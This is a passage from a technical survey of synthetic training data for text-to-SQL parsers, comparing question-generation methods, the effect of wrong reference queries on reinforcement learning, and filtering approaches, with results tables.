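The effect on the parser is harder to determine. In a chart of T5-Large's accuracy during training, the model did better with the generated pairs than with either older dataset, even when the question writer worked directly from SQL. The intermediate form improved the final result further, but Zhao and colleagues give no exact scores for the two versions. They also tried a smaller question writer, with 220 million parameters instead of 770 million. Its questions were about as useful for training as the larger writer's when both used the intermediate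 form, but the gap was wider when neither did. This makes sense if the rules do some of the work that would otherwise require a larger model.

### How much of the gain came from the SQL?

In the version published in 2023, which other papers cite as Hu and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues also removed the three improvements to the SQL one at a time. Each time, they generated the same number of pairs and trained the parser again. This parser could also use the values stored in the database, so its scores are a little higher than those above.

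| Generated pairs | Exact set match | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5 | 74.4 |
| With all improvements | 74.5 | 78.6 |
| Without column types | 72.3 | 76.7 |
| Without links between columns | 71.5 | 77.2 |
| Without distance weights | 73.7 | 76.6 |

When the queries lose the links between columns, the gain in exact set match disappears and the gain in execution accuracy falls from 4.2 points to 2.8. By either measure, better SQL accounts for a good part of the improvement. Some of that benefit may have come through the questions, because a query with a clear purpose is easier to put into words, but the experiment can't separate this from the direct effect of the SQL.

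The comparison with the older datasets is even further from the ideal test, because the datasets differ in their queries, their questions and the number of pairs. Wu and colleagues' grammar also produced only single-table queries, while many Spider questions require joins. Zhao and colleagues have good evidence that the quality of generated data matters, but much weaker evidence that the quality of the questions does.

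### The gain is largest when human pairs are scarce

Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of human pairs. They took query templates only from the pairs in use, so smaller samples also gave fewer templates (68 from 128 pairs, 746 from the full set). The scores are for exact set match on Spider.

| Human pairs | Human pairs only | With generated pairs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 19.1 | 46.3 | 27.2 |
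| 256 | 32.3 | 54.4 | 22.1 |
| 512 | 43.6 | 59.9 | 16.3 |
| 1,024 | 53.2 | 62.2 | 9.0 |
| 7,000 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 4.4 |

A parser trained on 128 human pairs plus generated data did better than one trained on 512 human pairs alone. The number of generated pairs per human pair fell from about 61 in the smallest experiment to about 3 in the largest.

The 27.2-point figure may be too optimistic for someone who has only 128 pairs. In the main experiment, the question writer had learned from all of Spider's training pairs. Zhao and colleagues say they restricted the templates to the smaller sample but don't mention retraining the question writer on it. If they kept the original writer, the "128-pair" parser benefited indirectly from thousands of human questions.

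The gain can also shrink when each question is about a single table. On SQUALL, a dataset of such questions with 9,000 human training pairs, 30,000 generated pairs raised execution accuracy only from 69.2% to 69.7%. The method's most useful improvement to the SQL involves links between tables, so it could not help there.

### Two question writers for the same queries

An experiment by Wu and colleagues comes much closer to the ideal test. They compared their clause-by-clause writer with one that translated the whole query at once. Both writers used the same kind of neural network, the same settings and the same system for generating queries. The table shows exact match, averaged over five training runs. DuSQL is a Chinese dataset whose databases, like Spider's, have several tables.

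| Dataset | No generated pairs | Whole query at once | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSQL | 80.1 | 79.7 | 81.2 |
| Spider | 59.7 | 58.8 | 61.8 |
| DuSQL | 53.7 | 53.4 | 60.5 |

The clause-by-clause questions produced the better parser on all three datasets, by 1.5 to 7.1 points. The other questions did not help. They led to losses of 0.3 to 0.9 points, but these are about as large as the variation between runs, so it is less certain that the questions did harm.

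An example suggests why. One query selects the horsepower of cars with a displacement of at most 10, newest first. The whole-query writer produced "list all horsepower year in descending order of year", which leaves out the displacement limit. The clause-by-clause question begins awkwardly, with a column name ("with edispl no higher than 10"), but it keeps every part of the query. If this example is typical, being faithful to the query helped the parser more than sounding natural. Wu and colleagues had no time for a proper human evaluation, so they give no figure for how often each writer made such mistakes.

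DuSQL's large gain may have another cause. The dataset's creators generated the original questions by machine before people corrected and reworded them. Wu and colleagues suspect that this made their own generated pairs resemble the test questions.

Poor questions can still help a weak parser. When Wu and colleagues removed BERT, the pretrained language model inside their WikiSQL parser, its accuracy fell to 61.0%. The whole-query questions raised it to 64.0%, and the clause-by-clause questions raised it to 66.1%. A weak parser can learn things from flawed examples that a stronger parser has already learned. This may also explain why researchers in 2018 reported gains from whole-query translation that Wu and colleagues could not reproduce with a stronger parser.

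Wu and colleagues' data did better in their own experiments than in those of Zhao and colleagues, where it lowered T5-3B's score by 0.9 points. Wu and colleagues generated pairs for the test databases, whereas Zhao and colleagues used only training databases and trained on the generated pairs before the human pairs. When Wu and colleagues tested that order on Spider, it raised accuracy only from 59.5% to 60.0%, while mixing the two kinds of pair raised it to 61.8%. Wang and colleagues reported the opposite. Mixing may have worked better for Wu and colleagues because a final round of training on human pairs about other databases makes the parser forget some of what it learned about the test databases.

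The number of generated pairs also mattered. On Spider, adding up to three for every human pair made no difference, and only the full set, with almost seven for every human pair, produced the gain. A comparison of question writers could therefore miss a real difference if the generated datasets are too small.

### RingSQL: four sets of questions for one set of queries

*RingSQL*, by Sterbentz and colleagues, comes closest to the ideal study. The system starts with a simple description of a database, which lists the things the database stores, their attributes and the links between them, each with a plain English name. The researchers wrote 32 templates and small query-building programs that use only such descriptions, so the same template works on any database.

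One template is for questions about whether one event happened before another. On a database of songs, the system fills the date slot with the release date, because the slot accepts only dates, and picks two song titles from the data. It may also add random conditions. Software then turns the completed template into SQL and fills in a matching question, which is correct but stiff. GPT-4o-mini rewords that question, given a prompt with the stiff question, the SQL, a short description of the database and three similar pairs from Spider.

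Sterbentz and colleagues tested which parts of this procedure matter by keeping the queries and changing the questions. They used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model on each set of questions. Consistency is UniEval's score for how well a question agrees with the reference, which is the stiff question. The last four columns show execution accuracy after a vote among eight answers, and the average covers six test sets. Spider-Syn is a version of Spider that replaces words from the database with synonyms.

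| Questions | Consistency | Naturalness | Spider (test) | Spider-Syn | BIRD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 79.60 | 66.05 | 47.46 | 67.96 |
| Stiff template questions | reference | 53.6 | 80.07 | 68.47 | 52.87 | 69.99 |
| Written from the SQL alone | 54.5 | 91.8 | 81.23 | 73.11 | 47.39 | 71.22 |
| Reworded from the template | 73.2 | 91.4 | 80.48 | 72.53 | 51.43 | 71.85 |
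| Reworded, with Spider examples | 75.1 | 89.3 | 82.53 | 72.24 | 53.13 | 72.70 |

All four versions helped, and the best was 2.71 points better than the worst. Comparing them in pairs reveals more than the averages do.

Rewording the stiff questions without examples raised naturalness from 54 to 91 and made the wording much more varied. The parsers' average accuracy rose by 1.9 points. The largest gain was 4.1 points on Spider-Syn, where questions avoid the database's own words. On BIRD, accuracy fell by 1.4 points, perhaps because the rewording lost some details.

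**Faithfulness.** The two versions without examples are a good test of faithfulness because their prompts were almost identical, except that one included the template question, and their questions were about equally natural and varied. Including the template question raised consistency from 54 to 73, but raised average accuracy by only 0.6 points. Accuracy rose by 4.0 points on BIRD (about 60 questions) and 2.1 points on Spider-DK, but fell slightly on the other four test sets.

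Adding the three examples from Spider to the prompt raised the average score by another 0.9 points, with gains of about 2 points on each of Spider's development and test sets. Sterbentz and colleagues think the examples taught the model the style of the benchmark. But only the prompts without examples told the model to be brief and avoid table and column names, which may explain why those versions did better on Spider-Syn.

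The results on BIRD are the clearest evidence that faithfulness matters. Training on fluent questions written from the SQL alone did not change accuracy on BIRD, while training on the stiff template questions raised it by 5.4 points. BIRD's queries are more complicated than Spider's, and the questions written from SQL alone were least faithful for complicated queries. Their consistency fell from about 0.54 for the simplest queries to 0.49 for the most complex, while the consistency of RingSQL's questions stayed between 0.74 and 0.84.

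The consistency scores probably exaggerate the difference. A model that has the template question in its prompt will tend to reuse the question's wording, and UniEval may score that wording higher even when another is just as accurate. The results on BIRD do not have this problem.

Reinforcement learning may also reduce the effect of unfaithful questions. If a question leaves out a condition, the parser's attempts will probably all fail to match the reference result, so the parser learns little from the pair. Ordinary fine-tuning would teach it to imitate the mismatched query. The results come from one small model with one score for each version, so differences of less than a point may be due to chance.

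### Changing the queries mattered more

Sterbentz and colleagues also varied the queries while keeping the same method of writing questions. RingSQL gets its queries from fixed templates for particular kinds of question, such as comparing dates, and from programs that combine different numbers of columns and links. Average accuracy across Spider's development and test sets and BIRD was 72.8% with both sources, 71.2% with only the programs and 64.7% with only the templates. The untrained model averaged 68.3% on the same sets, so training on the templates alone lowered its accuracy.

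The model, by contrast, averaged between 69.8% and 72.8% on these test sets when trained on each of the four sets of questions. A narrow choice of queries hurt this model far more than stiff or inaccurate questions did. This agrees with the results of Zhao and colleagues, where changing only the SQL removed much of the gain.

### RingSQL against other generated datasets

In their main experiment, Sterbentz and colleagues compared whole datasets by training four models on about 5,000 pairs from each. The models, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen, have 3 to 8 billion parameters. SynSQL-2.5M appears twice, once with queries of all difficulty levels and once with only complex ones. The accuracy columns are averages over the four models.

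| Training data | Naturalness | Six test sets | BIRD alone | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.18 | 45.4 | – |
| RingSQL | 89.3 | 69.80 | 50.2 | 4 of 4 |
| Text2SQL-Flow | 91.3 | 67.66 | 47.6 | 1 of 4 |
| SynSQL-2.5M, complex | 89.3 | 65.98 | 48.1 | 2 of 4 |
| SynSQL-2.5M, all levels | 89.4 | 65.25 | 45.9 | 1 of 4 |
| SENSE | about 78 | 64.38 | 44.4 | 1 of 4 |
| Spider (human) | 79.0 | 68.45 | 46.7 | 3 of 4 |
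| BIRD (human) | 83.8 | 68.51 | 48.5 | 3 of 4 |

RingSQL had the highest average accuracy, ahead of both human datasets. Three of the other generated sets lowered average accuracy. Two of these, the SynSQL-2.5M samples, were as fluent as RingSQL, so fluency cannot explain why RingSQL did better. The BIRD results above make faithfulness a plausible explanation, but this comparison doesn't establish it because the other datasets have no faithfulness scores.

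The datasets differ in more than their questions. Five of the six test sets are versions of Spider, which gives RingSQL an advantage, because its pairs are about Spider's databases and its rewording prompt contained Spider examples, while SynSQL-2.5M uses invented databases. This advantage can't fully explain RingSQL's better results, since it also did best on BIRD, whose databases it did not use. But the complex SynSQL-2.5M pairs also helped on BIRD. Much of their poor average comes from the smallest Llama model, which lost 7 points.

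The results for SENSE are especially hard to interpret. Yang, Hui and colleagues described pairs generated by GPT-4 on 503 databases, with slightly more joins than BIRD. But the sample in this experiment covers only 140 databases, the same number as the Spider sample, and has about half as many joins as BIRD. It matches Spider almost exactly in query length, variety of wording and naturalness. It may therefore have consisted mostly of Spider's own pairs. If so, two samples of nearly the same data led to averages four points apart, a larger gap than RingSQL's gain over the untrained models.

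Adding RingSQL pairs to human data gave mixed results. With 1,000 RingSQL pairs added, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's average rose from 68.3% to 71.8% when the human pairs came from Spider, but fell from 70.8% to 70.4% when they came from BIRD. Sterbentz and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on the same generated datasets and found inconsistent results, so their ranking of the datasets may apply only to reinforcement learning.

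### Does the choice of paraphraser matter?

Rewording is a convenient way to test question quality because each new question can keep the original's query. Li's doctoral thesis, *Semantic Parsing in Limited Resource Conditions* (2023), compared several ways of rewording questions for a database of pirate attacks on ships. A grammar with only 31 rules generated the original question-query pairs. Li then had different systems reword a sample of the questions and added the results to the original training data.

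Li reworded questions by back-translation, in which a translation system turns a question into another language and then back into English. The languages were Spanish, Telugu and Chinese. Li also reworded questions with BART, GPT-3 and Quillbot, a commercial rewriting tool. A round-trip check filtered the reworded questions. Li tested two parsers, one with the pretrained language model RoBERTa and one without any pretraining, on 154 questions written by people.

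| Paraphraser | Kept by the filter | Parser with RoBERTa | Parser without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.1 | 36.8 |
| Back-translation, Spanish | 30% | 42.9 | 37.4 |
| Back-translation, Telugu | 41% | 42.9 | 34.8 |
| Back-translation, Chinese | 16% | 45.4 | 36.8 |
| BART | 20% | 45.0 | 36.8 |
| GPT-3 | 53% | 47.1 | 43.9 |
| Quillbot | 55% | 50.7 | 41.3 |

The scores measure exact matches with the reference query, including the order of its parts. GPT-3 and Quillbot were the most useful for both parsers. Li concludes that back-translation reduced accuracy, but the figures give this little support. Back-translation through Spanish or Telugu lowered the RoBERTa parser's score by 0.2 points, less than one question, while Chinese raised it by 2.4. The worst result was for the parser without pretraining, which lost 1.9 points with Telugu, or three questions. When Li ignored the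 order of a query's parts, all three languages helped this parser.

Back-translation did produce some bad questions. One original question asked which weapon pirates had used to rob a supply vessel on a certain date at a certain place. The version translated through Chinese left out both the pirates and the date. The filter removed most of the questions translated through Chinese, which may be why the rest did no harm.

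The filter also makes the comparison less exact, because it left more than three times as many questions from Quillbot as from the Chinese translations. Quillbot's better results could come partly from having more reworded questions. Quantity alone cannot explain everything, though, because when Li combined the questions from all the paraphrasers, the parser with RoBERTa scored 46.8%, 3.9 points less than with Quillbot's alone. That gap is only six of the 154 test questions.

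Variety alone did not make a paraphraser useful. The Chinese translations were the most varied by one measure of how much the questions differ from one another. GPT-3's questions stayed closest to the originals but were among the most useful for training, probably because more of them kept the right meaning.

### Does a larger model write more useful text?

The obvious way to get better questions is to generate them with a larger model. The most systematic evidence on whether this helps comes from outside semantic parsing. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite web pages, then trained new models on an equal mix of rewritten text and ordinary web pages. Each new model had 1.2 billion parameters and learned from about 21 billion tokens (words or word fragments). They averaged each model's scores on 12 tests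 of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics.

The instructions given to the rewriting model made a large difference to the average score. With the same 1-billion-parameter rewriter, the average was 11.81 when the prompt asked for the knowledge in a page and 15.31 when it asked for a mathematical word problem with a solution. The best ordinary web text scored 13.77.

The rewriter's size mattered much less above a certain point. With the mathematics prompt, the score was 13.80 with a rewriter of 270 million parameters, 15.31 with 1 billion and 14.76 with 27 billion. Repeated runs varied by up to about half a point, so the 27-billion rewriter was probably no better than the 1-billion one, but not clearly worse. Using a rewriter with 4 billion parameters did help with a more complicated prompt, which required the model to plan before rewriting.

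Text-to-SQL studies suggest something similar. Cai and colleagues found little difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on Spider, though more on BIRD. Zhao and colleagues' smaller question-writing model did nearly as well as their larger one once it had an easier text to translate. The successful methods in this section all give the model this kind of help. Wu and colleagues split the query into clauses, Zhao and colleagues rewrote it in a form closer to English, and Sterbentz and colleagues supplied a correct question to reword. A researcher with a limited budget may gain more from such help than from a larger model.

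Niklaus and colleagues also found that neat, complete text was not always the best training material. They examined 1,000 mathematics problems from each of two rewriters of the same size, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2. Every Qwen 3 problem had a separate question and solution, but 115 began with the same words. Only 68% of the SmolLM2 problems had complete solutions, but no opening appeared more than three times. The models trained on SmolLM2's text did better. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to the text's variety, although SmolLM2's specific training in rewriting could also have contributed.

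Applying that finding directly to question–query pairs would be risky. In general pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word, and it can learn a good deal from an unfinished mathematics problem. A parser, however, learns to match each question to a specific query. If the question leaves out a condition that the query includes, the parser may learn to add conditions that nobody asked for.

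## What do wrong pairs do to training, and how are they filtered out?

A pair can be wrong because the question leaves out a condition or has two possible readings, or because the program doesn't run or computes something meaningless. The kind of error affects how much the pair harms training and whether a filter can detect it.

### Four kinds of error

Each of these pairs for the college database has a different fault.

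| Fault | Question | Program |
|---|---|---|
| The program fails to run | What are the teachers' courses called? | `SELECT title FROM teachers` |
| The program runs but makes no sense | What is the average course number? | `SELECT AVG(course_id) FROM courses` |
| The question omits or invents a condition | Which courses have more than 50 students? | `SELECT title FROM courses WHERE enrolled > 50 AND day = 'Friday'` |
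| The question is ambiguous | Who teaches the most? | A query that finds the teacher with the most courses |

The database reports an error for the missing `title` column. It runs the other three queries normally and returns 102.5 as the average course number. The last two results look right because the only course with more than 50 students happens to meet on a Friday, so the extra condition changes nothing, and because Smith teaches both the most courses and the most students.

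Human annotators make similar mistakes. In BIRD's training set, Zhu and colleagues found a query that sorted products by a column the table does not have. Another calculated the range of basketball players' body-mass index without excluding players whose height or weight was missing. A third was supposed to find users with a tweet that had over 1,000 likes, but its condition was `Likes > 10`.

### Why some errors turn into rules

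Suppose 30 of 100 training pairs about the college are wrong. If the errors are random, with a wrong column in one query and a missing join in another, each particular mistake is rare. The right pattern is still the most common for most kinds of question, so the parser can learn it.

The outcome is different if all 30 queries contain the same mistake. The question "How many teachers have a course with more than 20 students?" requires this query:

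```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT teacher_id) FROM courses WHERE enrolled > 20
```

If a column lists four teachers' names and Smith appears twice, a query that counts them with the keyword `DISTINCT` returns 3, and one without it returns 4. If 40 of 100 generated questions require `DISTINCT` and 30 of their queries lack it, three-quarters of the relevant examples omit the keyword. The parser will probably learn to omit it too, even though 70% of all the pairs are correct.

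Something like this happened with BIRD. When Zhu and colleagues tested a model trained on the uncorrected pairs, it used `DISTINCT` correctly in only 5 of 30 problems that require it.

Generated pairs may be even more prone to systematic errors, because a single grammar or language model can produce thousands of them. If a grammar rule matches "or more" with `>` instead of `>=`, every pair built from that rule is wrong in the same way.

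### How a wrong query earns a reward

In reinforcement learning, a wrong reference query can lead to the parser being rewarded for a mistake and penalised for a correct answer. Suppose the reference for the question about teachers lacks `DISTINCT`, and the parser makes eight attempts. Two also omit the keyword and return 4, so they are rewarded for matching the reference. Five are correct and return 3, so they are penalised for not matching it. One fails because of a misspelt column name.

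GRPO gives each attempt an advantage, a score $A_i$ that compares its reward with those of the other attempts. A quarter of the attempts match the reference, as in the earlier example, so the advantage is again about +1.73 for each match and −0.58 for each of the other six. Training therefore makes the two wrong queries that match it more likely. The five correct queries get the same negative advantage as the query that failed to run. With a correct reference, the five correct queries would have had an advantage of +0.77, and the two wrong ones −1.29.

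This only happens if at least one attempt matches the wrong reference. If the reference mistakenly contained `enrolled > 200`, it would return 0. Probably none of the eight attempts would match, so the parser would learn nothing from the question. The most harmful references are therefore likely to be those with a mistake the parser already tends to make.

Questions with no matching attempt are common. In *COAL-SQL*, Cai, Pan and colleagues (2027) found that 15.1% of their training examples had no correct attempt out of eight at the start of training. About half of the training examples came from BIRD and the rest were generated. They noticed that the failures were concentrated on complex queries, but a wrong reference could also cause every attempt to be marked as wrong.

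Their remedy is to give a larger model the reference query and have it write a worked solution, which the parser learns to imitate. The system accepts a solution if its final query returns the same result as the reference, so when the reference is wrong, it can accept a convincing explanation of a wrong answer. Adding these solutions raised accuracy on BIRD from 63.2% to 63.8%, which suggests that they did no overall harm. But BIRD's test questions may contain the same kinds of error as its training set, in which case a parser could score higher by learning those errors.

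### Can reinforcement learning tolerate wrong answers?

In 2025, several research groups reported that reinforcement learning hardly needs correct answers. Shao and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems whose reference answers were supposedly all wrong. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test, was within 5% of that of the same model trained on correct answers. They suggested that the model had already learned to reason during pretraining, so it could improve without correct answers. Lv and colleagues found that a model still improved when they reversed up to 40% of its rewards at random. If the same were true of text-to-SQL, careful filtering would be mostly unnecessary.

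Zhu and Kang (2026), who also worked on the verified BIRD pairs, dispute these findings in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They inspected 20 of the supposedly wrong answers that Shao and colleagues had used and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original dataset listed only one. In other cases, the checking software had failed to recognise the listed answer when it was written in a different format.

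To remove "wrong" answers that were actually correct, Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem. Software and a second language model then compared the "wrong" answers with these lists. This excluded 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. Finally, they checked 100 of the second model's decisions by hand and found no mistakes.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong answers. Its accuracy was 9.0% lower on MATH-500 than when it was trained on correct answers, and 8.5% to 10.0% lower on problems from two mathematics competitions. Accuracy fell by 1.5% even when only 10% of the answers were wrong.

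The model trained on wrong answers still did better than the untrained model when each had a single attempt, so part of the earlier finding holds. But a model rewarded only for putting its final answer in the required format did at least as well. When the models had several attempts at each problem, the one trained on wrong answers did worse than the untrained model. It had apparently learned how to present an answer but not how to solve more problems.

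The model had produced the wrong answers itself before training, so it could easily produce them again. It earned 149% more reward on the wrong answers than on the correct ones, and its attempts became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. When they used random whole numbers as the reference answers instead, accuracy fell 6.7% to 27.8% below the untrained model's. Random errors can therefore do serious harm when there are no correct answers to outweigh them.

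The contamination does not explain the result of Lv and colleagues, who reversed rewards at random. Zhu and Kang object that random reversal is a poor model of real errors. With 40% of rewards reversed at random, a correct attempt still earns a reward more often than a wrong one. But when the reference query is wrong, the correct answer never earns a reward.

Zhu and Kang took a random sample of 600 text-to-SQL pairs from BIRD's training set. One researcher proposed corrections and another checked them, and they found errors in 372 pairs (62%). They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, once on the original pairs and once on the corrected ones, and tested them on 498 BIRD questions that the company Arcwise had corrected. All five models did worse when trained on the original pairs, by 5.7% to 12.1%.

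This is strong evidence that real annotation errors do harm, because the two training sets contain the same 600 examples apart from the corrections. The size of the effect may differ on larger datasets. Each model was trained on every wrong reference ten times, whereas a model trained on millions of generated pairs may go through each pair only once.

Changing the training algorithm did not make up for wrong answers. On mathematics problems with half of the answers wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to ordinary GRPO. None was consistently better, and all were 3.1% to 7.3% less accurate than GRPO trained on correct answers. One of them, PGFC, adjusts the rewards for a known error rate, but it did not help consistently even with the true rate. PGFC treats errors as equally likely on every question, but real errors cluster on certain kinds of question, such as those requiring `DISTINCT`.

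### How many human pairs are wrong?

Zhu and colleagues put their own audit of BIRD alongside earlier ones. In 2023, Pourreza and Rafiei looked for three types of error in part of the training set. Arcwise corrected BIRD Mini-Dev, a set of about 500 test questions, and *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* later examined the same set more closely.

| Data | Audit | Share with an error |
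|---|---|---|
| BIRD, part of the training set | Pourreza and Rafiei | 18.2% |
| BIRD, 600 training pairs | Zhu and Kang | 62.0% |
| BIRD, about 2,500 training pairs | Zhu and colleagues | 61.1% |
| BIRD Mini-Dev | Arcwise | 32.3% |
| BIRD Mini-Dev | *Pervasive Annotation Errors* | 52.8% |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | *Pervasive Annotation Errors* | 62.8% |

The error rates depend heavily on how thoroughly the auditors looked and what they counted as an error. In the sample of 2,500, the SQL was wrong in 52.1% of cases, the question in 26.2% and the accompanying note of outside knowledge in 18.2%. Some of these faults depend on how strict the auditor is. For example, Zhu and colleagues count a query as wrong if it returns only one film when several tie for the most ratings, but some annotators might accept a single film.

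Their checking procedure had five stages:

1. A language model, OpenAI's o3, looked for errors and suggested corrections. It could run up to 30 queries on the database for each pair.
2. A SQL expert examined the pair using a checklist, before reading the model's report, and then drafted a correction.
3. Another expert checked the draft and looked for further errors. If the two disagreed, a third expert revised the pair.
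4. Where the disagreement remained, three experts discussed it until they agreed. They dropped the pair if the database could not answer the question.
5. Software checked that the corrected query returned at least one row, and that its result differed from that of the original query.

Of the first-round corrections, 16.2% failed the later check, so a single expert would have left or introduced many errors. Only five pairs caused a conflict that required discussion.

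Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B on the corrected pairs and, separately, on BIRD's original training set. The model trained on the corrected pairs was 11.0 and 16.1 points more accurate on two corrected versions of BIRD Mini-Dev. Thinking Machines reports that Kimi-K2.6 reached 88.55% on one of these versions with corrected pairs alone, before the changes to the reward.

Part of the advantage on BIRD may come from learning one research group's way of handling ties and duplicates. The same group corrected the training pairs and worked on the final corrections to the test questions. The gains of 11.8 and 14.0 points on two versions of Spider 2.0 are better evidence of a general benefit. But the corrections also made the training queries more complex, with almost three times as many subqueries, which could have helped on Spider 2.0.

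Human data is therefore a flawed standard for judging generated pairs. If a generated dataset gets the same quality score as BIRD, as many as half of its queries could still be wrong. Synthetic pretraining is usually followed by training on human pairs, which can correct errors the parser learned from generated pairs but can also teach it the annotators' mistakes.

Careful checking does not remove every ambiguity either. Zhu and colleagues examined the questions that their best model still got wrong on the corrected tests. They judged that in 69% of these failures, the model had given a valid answer to a different reading of the question.

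### Filtering by running the query

The filter that takes the least compute runs each query and discards those that fail. Many systems also discard queries that return nothing, because an empty result often indicates a senseless condition, such as a population equal to "mississippi". In reinforcement learning, pairs with empty results also let a parser earn the full reward with a trivial query such as `SELECT 1 WHERE False`, which always returns nothing. But discarding them excludes some reasonable questions, such as "Which courses meet on Sunday?" on a database with no Sunday courses.

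Cai, Pan and colleagues report that these checks removed most of their generated queries. Their system gives a language model the outline of a query, with blanks for the names and values, and asks it to fill them in for one of BIRD's databases. Only 29.9% of the resulting queries ran, and 78.1% of those returned at least one row. After a further check that the query still had the required structure, 22.6% of all the queries remained, and the system wrote questions only for these.

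Running a query doesn't test whether it matches the question, so a pair with a missing condition passes as easily as a correct one. The other common filters therefore all compare the question with the query in some way.

### The round-trip check and the questions it loses

In the GAZP experiments, training on generated pairs raised accuracy only when the pairs had passed a round-trip check, in which a parser had to recover the program from the question.

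Suppose 300 of 1,000 generated pairs are wrong, and a check keeps 60% of the right pairs and 10% of the wrong ones.

| | Before | Kept | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right pairs | 700 | 420 | 280 |
| Wrong pairs | 300 | 30 | 270 |
| Total | 1,000 | 450 | 550 |

The share of wrong pairs falls from 30% to 30/450, or 6.7%. However, just over half of the discarded pairs were right. In general, if a share $w$ of the pairs is wrong and the filter keeps a share $a$ of the right pairs and $b$ of the wrong ones, the share of wrong pairs that remains is

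$$w' = \frac{bw}{bw + a(1-w)}$$

The same filter would leave 20.7% wrong pairs if 61% were wrong at the start, as in the audited sample of BIRD, so a good filter doesn't remove the need for a good generator.

The check keeps the questions that the parser can already answer, so the 280 right pairs it discards are not a random selection. Losing a random selection would not matter much, because a generator can easily write more. For example, the parser will probably recover the query for courses with more than 50 students from "Which courses have more than 50 students?" It is more likely to fail on "Which classes pull in over 50 people?", because it has to connect "classes" with `courses` and "pull in" with `enrolled`. If the parser fails, the check discards a correct pair that would have taught it both connections.

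Suppose 500 of the 700 right pairs have familiar wording and 200 have unusual wording. If the filter keeps 80% of the familiar ones and 10% of the unusual ones, 400 and 20 remain. That is 60% of the right pairs, but the share with unusual wording has fallen from 29% to 5%. Generating more pairs with the same method and filter would not bring that share back up.

The check also tends to keep pairs whose errors the parser shares. If the parser translates "50 or more" as `> 50`, a pair with the same mistake passes. A pair can also pass by chance when two different queries return the same result. A second database for each question, like those Habibollah and Rafiei generated for testing parsers, would expose some of these chance matches, but not the shared errors.

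### Agreement among several samples

Pairs can also be filtered by having a model write several queries for each question, grouping the queries by result, and keeping the pair only if the largest group's result matches that of the pair's own program. Li and colleagues used the same kind of grouping to choose worked solutions for SynSQL-2.5M. Using several queries reduces the effect of occasional mistakes. If a model is right 70% of the time and its mistakes are independent, at least three out of five queries will be right 84% of the time.

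The same arithmetic works against the filter when the mistakes are systematic. Suppose a model omits `DISTINCT` five times out of six. In 96% of cases, at least three of its five queries will lack the keyword. The filter will then usually reject a correct pair and accept one that contains the error, and taking more samples will make this more likely. Using models from different developers might expose more of these errors, though the models can still share mistakes.

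Agreement can also be low because a question is ambiguous. For "Who teaches the most?", half of the queries might count courses and half might count students. This split is a useful warning, but the filter can detect it only if the two counts give different answers. On the college database they give the same answer, so the filter would accept the pair.

### A language model as judge

A language model can compare the question with the program directly, without having to write a program from the question. In principle, it can therefore accept a question whose wording would confuse a parser. In *COAL-SQL*, the model checks for missing conditions, reversed sorting and other differences in meaning, and it accepted 84.7% of the pairs that reached it. But the same model wrote the questions, so it may have missed its own errors.

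In the audit by Zhu and colleagues, the o3 reviewer was usually right when it reported an error (90.6% precision), but it missed about three-quarters of the errors that the experts found (24.5% recall).

If these figures apply to whole pairs, discarding everything the reviewer flagged would lower the error rate in BIRD only from 61% to 55%. Out of 1,000 pairs, 611 would be wrong. The reviewer would flag about 150 of them, along with 15 correct pairs, and the remaining 835 would still include 461 wrong ones. Newer models may do better, and errors in generated pairs may be easier to find than those that human annotators overlooked. Even so, a low number of flagged pairs is poor evidence that a dataset is clean.

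### AGRO-SQL: inspecting the disagreements

*AGRO-SQL* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) combines a round-trip check with a judge. A trained parser answers each generated question, and software compares its query with the one in the pair. If they differ, a language model judges the pair, and the system regenerates it only if the judge finds a fault. The system repeats this process for several rounds. The researchers also expand the databases to make accidental matches less likely.

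This should keep many of the unusual questions that an ordinary round-trip check would lose, because pairs the parser fails on are inspected rather than discarded. It misses errors when the parser produces the same wrong query as the pair, since there is no disagreement to inspect. Yang, Xiao and colleagues aim for data with "zero-noise" labels, but acknowledge that matching results cannot guarantee that a question is faithful to its query.

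They tested the system with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

| Version | BIRD | Spider |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.7 | 88.4 |
| With ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.2 | 89.3 |
| Full system | 72.1 | 89.1 |

The gain of almost nine points on BIRD is weak evidence of the filter's effect, because the model in the full system can also run queries and revise its answer over several turns after seeing the results, and it receives extra descriptions of the columns. A vote among several answers accounts for another 1.4 points. The reinforcement learning in the full system used BIRD's human pairs, so any benefit from the filtered pairs would have to come from the earlier fine-tuning. Yang, Xiao and colleagues did not compare filtered with unfiltered pairs.

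### SemanticAgent: repairing pairs

Gao and colleagues try to repair faulty pairs instead of discarding them. Their system, SemanticAgent, runs each query and uses its notes on the database to check that the columns have the intended meaning, the joins follow real links between tables, and the calculations suit the data. It then rewrites any faulty part of the question or query and checks the pair again, up to a fixed number of times.

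Gao and colleagues compared their method with three others, using the same amount of generated data and the same training procedure for each. They also measured how many of the generated queries ran and had a language model judge whether those queries matched their questions. These are the results for BIRD with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, in percent.

| Method | Parser's accuracy | Queries that ran | Of those, judged to match |
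|---|---|---|---|
| CodeS | 57.2 | 91.4 | 95.1 |
| SynQL | 59.6 | 90.1 | 92.2 |
| OmniSQL's method | 59.8 | 94.8 | 97.4 |
| SemanticAgent | 62.4 | 92.1 | 91.3 |

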